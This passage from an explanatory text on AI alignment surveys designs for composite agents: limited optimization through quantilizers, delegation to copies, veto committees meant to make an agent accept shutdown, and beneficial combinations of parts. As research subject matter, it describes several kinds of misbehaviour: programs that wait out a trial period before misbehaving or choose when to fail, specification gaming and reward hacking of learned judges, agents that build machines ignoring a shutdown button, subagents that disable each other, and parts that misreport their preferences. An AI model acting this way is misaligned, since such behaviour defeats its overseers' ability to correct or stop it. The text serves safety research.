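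Demski and Garrabrant add that strong optimizers found this way will tend to become agents, because acting like an agent helps with most objectives. For example, one stair-designing program might use the house plans as given, while another requests a new measurement whenever the plans look wrong. The second will design better stairs, so a search for good stairs will favor it. A program that also persuades the architect to enlarge the stairwell may score higher still. The house-builder only searched for good designs, but it would then have a part that influences other people to get better stairs.

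The house-builder could restrict its search to short programs, which have less room for a hidden exception, or to fast ones, which have less time to scheme. Demski and Garrabrant show that the builder still couldn't calculate a safe trial period, or even the average period needed for programs of a given length. Limiting speed doesn't change this, because a little more code can delay a program's misbehavior much longer.

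Another safeguard is to simulate the end of the trial many times, so that a program waiting to misbehave until the trial ends can't tell when it really has. Demski and Garrabrant expect a program to learn poorly from this, because ordinary training aims at good average performance. A planner that fails in 1 house out of 1,000 has an excellent average. That may be acceptable if it fails at random, but a planner that chooses when to fail could choose a crowded theater.

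Non-agent parts therefore suit jobs where the principal can describe the candidates in advance and be sure that none of them can act or optimize. This covers much engineering, but not problems the principal can solve only by finding a program that solves them.

### Choosing from a trusted distribution

A quantilizer optimizes for a score, but only to a limited extent. Jessica Taylor proposed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the proposal, gives the example of a program that is told to win money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash.

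To use a quantilizer, the house-builder needs a trusted distribution of options, such as the staircases that experienced builders would draw, weighted by how often they would draw each one. It ranks these by score, keeps the top fraction f, and picks from that fraction at random.

Suppose the scores of staircases from the trusted distribution are too high by c points on average. Demski and Garrabrant explain that the score of a quantilizer's choice will then be too high by at most c/f points on average. If c is 0.01 and f is 0.1, the limit is 0.01/0.1 = 0.1 points.

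To see why, imagine 1,000 equally likely staircases. An average error of 0.01 points adds up to 10 points. In the worst case, all of that error is in the 100 highest-scoring staircases, which would then be overrated by an average of 10/100 = 0.1 points. This limit holds even if the quantilizer doesn't know which staircases are overrated. A maximizer has no such limit, because the single staircase it picks could be overrated by all 10 points. If the house-builder could accept an average error of at most 0.05 points, it would set f to 0.01/0.05 = 0.2.

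By the same reasoning, a quantilizer limits the risk of rare disasters. Carey (2019) states in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that a quantilizer never makes an option more than 1/f times as likely as it was in the trusted distribution. If one in 10,000 of the builders' staircase designs would collapse, a quantilizer with f at 0.1 has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking such a design.

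The guarantee depends on the house-builder's estimate of c, which can be badly wrong if the errors are rare and large. Suppose the score is 100 points too high for 1 staircase in 10,000 and correct for the rest. The average error is 0.01 points, but an expert who checks 500 random staircases has a 95 percent chance of finding no error. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) describes this pattern in current language models, where a model that judges outputs can be right about typical ones but overrate a few unusual ones. The paper proposes a way to choose which outputs experts should label before training begins, so that developers can correct the judge. In tests on clinical notes and on flattery of users, exploitation of the judge's errors persisted after corrections based on the model's own outputs, but the proposed method reduced it.

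Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out in the average. Suppose the top 100 staircases are each overrated by 1,000 points, and one of the other 900 is underrated by 100,000. The average error is zero, yet the quantilizer's choice is 1,000 points worse than its score. Carey proves that quantilizers give the best possible guarantee when there is a limit on how much better an option can be than its score. Without such a limit, a designer can get a better guarantee by copying the trusted distribution or, in some cases, by maximizing the score.

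Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks with scores that a maximizer could exploit. One score was meant to make a hopping robot travel but rewarded it for leaning forward, so the maximizer made the robot lean until it fell over. Another rewarded a car for being far to the right instead of for reaching the finish line, so the maximizer kept the car on a hill. In a pinball game, the maximizer trapped the ball between two bumpers and collected points indefinitely.

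The quantilizers learned from recordings of people doing each task and did better than the maximizer in all three. Compared with a program that imitated all the recordings, they did substantially better only in the hopping task when they imitated the top 1 percent. They did somewhat worse in the other two tasks. The theoretical guarantee applied only to pinball, so the experiments support limited optimization more than they support the theorem. Carey points out that the programs had only a sample of human behavior and only approximated a true quantilizer.

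A designer also has to decide how small to make f. A smaller f gives higher scores but a weaker guarantee, and Demski and Garrabrant worry that this tempts designers to keep lowering it until the system suddenly fails. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies a similar choice in systems that draw several answers from a language model and select among them by score. As selection gets stronger, the true quality of the answers can rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Designers can't tell from the score alone which of these is happening.

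The choice is worse when the problem is hard. If only one in a million ordinary plans would solve it, the house-builder needs an f of about one in a million to find one that works. With c still at 0.01, the limit on the average error becomes 10,000 points.

The guarantee also weakens when the quantilizer makes many separate choices. Suppose a market will crash if a trader sells heavily ten days in a row. Human traders sell heavily on one day in ten, independently of earlier days, so the chance of one doing so for ten days in a row is 1 in 10 billion. If heavy selling always scores in the top tenth, a quantilizer that chooses each day's trades separately, with f at 0.1, sells heavily every day and causes the crash. If it chose a complete ten-day plan in one step, the chance of a crash would be at most 1 in a billion. But a trusted distribution over complete plans is harder to obtain, because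 each plan is longer and people have carried out fewer of them.

Demski and Garrabrant note that a quantilizer has no particular reason to build successors that are limited in the same way. Its limit applies only to how it chooses its own plans. Suppose that 1 in 50 of the plans that human builders would make includes running an ordinary optimizer without limits, and that all of these plans score in the top tenth. A quantilizer that picks at random from the top tenth will then start such an optimizer 20 percent of the time.

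### Delegating to copies

A principal that already has an agent it trusts could use copies of that agent as helpers. Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei proposed a version of this in 2018, usually called amplification. When the agent gets a question that is too hard for it, it splits the question into easier ones and gives each to a copy of itself. The copies can split their questions again, forming a tree. The answers pass back up the tree, and each copy combines the ones it receives. If every agent above the bottom level asks five questions and the tree has four levels below the original agent, 781 agents work on the problem, including the original.

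This approach is attractive because nobody has to write down the agent's values for a more capable successor. Demski and Garrabrant describe it as making the original agent more capable while keeping its values. In principle, copies of a human professional could each spend an hour on a small piece of a problem and together solve one that would take a single person months.

Shared values don't prevent every conflict, though. A copy asked only for the quickest way out of a room will choose the left door, even if it cares as much as the original agent about reaching the loading dock, because the dock wasn't in the question. Adding the missing context would make each subquestion harder to answer.

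Demski and Garrabrant see a more serious danger in the amount of computing power the tree gives the agent. Suppose the original agent can't find a clever way to design a staircase, so it asks its copies to try all of the roughly one million combinations of 20 optional features and return the highest-scoring design. Each copy compares a few designs and honestly reports the best, but together they run a powerful search for errors in the score. The original agent receives only the winning design and may not notice what is wrong with it.

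If the agent asks its copies to search through programs instead of designs, the program they select may be an optimizer with its own objective. One of the copies would then run it and pass its output up the tree. The answer would come from that optimizer, even though all 781 agents had good intentions.

The agent could refuse to ask for the best of a very large set of options. This would keep the search weak but give up some of the power the tree was supposed to provide. Having each copy act as a quantilizer would bring back the problem of many separate choices. Amplification therefore helps pass on values, but the agent must already know how to divide a problem without creating harmful parts.

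### Committees with a veto

A designer can give the parts different aims and let them act only when they all consent. John Wentworth and David Lorell proposed a committee of this kind to make an agent obey a shutdown button.

The agent contains a work subagent, which maximizes a utility function for normal work, and a shutdown subagent, which maximizes one for a safe shutdown. Both must approve every action, or the agent takes a default action, such as doing nothing. Each subagent plans as though something outside the world had fixed the position of the shutdown button, unpressed for the work subagent and pressed for the shutdown subagent, so neither expects any action to change it.

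In the construction example from Soares and colleagues, an agent built machines that ignored its shutdown button in order to gain 0.001 points. With illustrative values for doing nothing, the committee faces this choice:

| First action | Work subagent | Shutdown subagent | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing (default) | 0 | −1 | |
| Build machines that stop | 100 | 0 | Both approve |
| Build machines that ignore the button | 100.001 | −1,000,000 | Shutdown subagent vetoes |

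Unlike the agent with utility indifference, the committee gives weight to a safe shutdown from the start, because the shutdown subagent has a vote and is sure that the shutdown button will be pressed.

The subagents also agree that the work subagent will later control the agent if nobody presses the button, and that the shutdown subagent will control it if somebody does. Each is certain that it will get control, so each thinks it gives up nothing by agreeing. The agent then shuts down when it should. It also has no reason to build a device that presses the button if a coin lands tails, because neither subagent believes that such a device could work.

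The main criticism of this design is that its reliance on false beliefs leads the agent to accept bad bets. Suppose the operator is equally likely to decide for or against a shutdown. A stranger offers to pay the agent $3 if the button's final position differs from the operator's decision, and asks for $2 if they match. Each subagent thinks the button is fixed whatever the operator decides, so it sees an even chance of a mismatch and expects to gain 50 cents. Both approve the bet, but the operator actually controls the button, so the agent loses $2 almost every time.

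Wentworth suggested adding a third subagent that uses accurate beliefs and profits by correcting the others' bets. It's unclear whether that subagent would bring back a motive to influence the button. A designer might also accept small losses of this kind in exchange for a correctable agent. But the same false beliefs could affect more important decisions, and anyone who understood the design could exploit them repeatedly.

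The veto also doesn't settle how the subagents should split the gains from agreeing. Suppose one plan is worth 100 points to the work subagent and 1 to the shutdown subagent, while another is worth 10 and 50. Both subagents prefer either plan to doing nothing. Wentworth and Lorell want the work subagent to have most of the bargaining power, so that the agent is useful before a shutdown. A critic replied that a designer can't simply assign this power to one side when both have a real veto. The shutdown subagent could threaten to block everything unless it gets the plan worth 50 to it. If the work subagent makes the same threat to get the other plan, they may end up doing nothing, like Schelling's buyer and seller who make incompatible final offers.

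The default action matters for the same reason. The shutdown subagent will veto everything if doing nothing is its best outcome, and it can demand almost any concession if doing nothing is terrible for the work subagent.

More realistic versions need more subagents. To allow the button to be pressed on any of 30 days, Wentworth and Lorell would use one subagent for each day on which the first press could come and one for the case where it never comes. If each of these 31 subagents had an independent 1 percent chance of blocking a useful plan, the plan would be blocked 27 percent of the time. One reader worried that the group could never invest, because a subagent that is sure of a shutdown tomorrow would reject giving anything up today. Wentworth replied that the shutdown subagents have a different utility function, which need not count that loss. This may well work once someone has designed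 such a function.

The committee doesn't protect everything that a shutdown depends on, either. Both subagents want an accurate reading of the button, since each expects the reading to favor it, but neither has a reason to keep the operators alive or the button within reach. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge this, along with the risk that a subagent acts outside the committee instead of bargaining within it. A subagent that could disable its partner would escape the veto. The design conflicts with the non-adversarial principle unless something prevents the subagents from looking for ways to disable each other. A large difference in their abilities would make the problem worse.

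### When a combination benefits every member

A committee should be more stable if every member prefers it to acting alone. Lee and colleagues model agents as probability distributions and prove several results about when this is possible. They measure welfare as an average log probability, so values closer to zero are better.

Their proofs include a method for combining the parts in a way that benefits all of them. To apply it to stairs, suppose two parts prefer pine but disagree about the next-best material. We can combine the parts by multiplying their probabilities with equal weights or by averaging those probabilities.

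| | Pine | Oak | Glass | Welfare of the part concerned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part A alone | 89.9% | 10% | 0.1% | −0.33 |
| Part B alone | 89.9% | 0.1% | 10% | −0.33 |
| Both, multiplied | 97.8% | 1.1% | 1.1% | −0.20 for each |
| Both, averaged | 89.9% | 5.05% | 5.05% | −0.56 for each |

Multiplying helps both parts because it moves probability away from the options they disagree about and toward their shared favorite. Averaging is equivalent to letting a randomly chosen part decide, so each part often gets an option it strongly dislikes. Lee and colleagues prove that averaging can never make some parts better off without making others worse off, however many parts or outcomes there are. Multiplying also gives every part a kind of veto, since any outcome to which one part gives zero probability has zero probability in the combination.

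Some sets of agents can't form a beneficial combination under any weights. Suppose one agent chooses pine 90 percent of the time, another chooses oak 90 percent of the time, and each splits the remaining 10 percent equally between the other two materials. Each would gain only if the combination chose its favorite more than 90 percent of the time, and it can't do that for both. Agents that are all nearly identical to the combination can't all gain either, so the extra welfare has to come from differences between them.

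Lee and colleagues prove that when a combination benefits all its members, any agent close enough to that combination can also be divided into parts that all gain. This is useful for trained networks, which change a little with every update, but the theorem doesn't establish how large a change is safe.

Strengthening a good part of a composite agent can also strengthen a bad one if the whole must stay nearly the same. Suppose a composite gives a weight of 0.3 to a careful part, 0.3 to an equally careless one and 0.4 to a neutral one. Raising the careful part's weight to 0.4 without changing the overall behavior requires raising the careless part's weight to 0.4 and lowering the neutral part's to 0.2. Lee and colleagues offer this mechanism as an explanation of the "Waluigi effect", in which training a language model to be helpful can make it easier for users to bring out a hostile character.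 In their model, bringing out the hostile part and then suppressing it reduces bad outcomes more than strengthening the good part alone. They present this as a theoretical baseline and don't claim to have found such parts in any particular network.

These theorems take each member's preferences as given, but a capable member might misreport them. In the staircase example, part A could claim that it would never choose glass. The combination would then choose pine about 99 percent of the time and never choose glass, and A's welfare would rise from −0.20 to −0.13. Members can therefore have a reason to mislead each other even when the committee benefits all of them.

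A principal may need several designs at once, because they address different conflicts. Difference rewards, internal markets, utility indifference and central checks address conflicts that the four designs above do not, but they too depend on conditions that nobody can yet guarantee.

| Design | Conflict it addresses | Unmet assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Parts that are not agents | A part pursues an aim of its own | The principal can describe every candidate and rule out those that act or optimize |
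| Quantilizer | A part exploits errors in its score | The average error is known and small, and successors keep the limit |
| Delegation to copies | A helper has different values | The copies can split a task without starting a harmful search |
| Veto committee | An agent resists shutdown or builds machines that do | The subagents bargain successfully, and neither can disable the other |
| Difference rewards | Parallel processes gain at each other's expense | The principal can calculate the total without each process |
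| Internal market | Parts take credit for others' work | The parts don't collude, and the principal can divide their world into property |
| Utility indifference | An agent tries to control its own shutdown button | The agent's helpers will accept shutdown too |
| Central check | A team of agents exceeds the user's limits | The request makes the limits clear, and the user reads what they approve |
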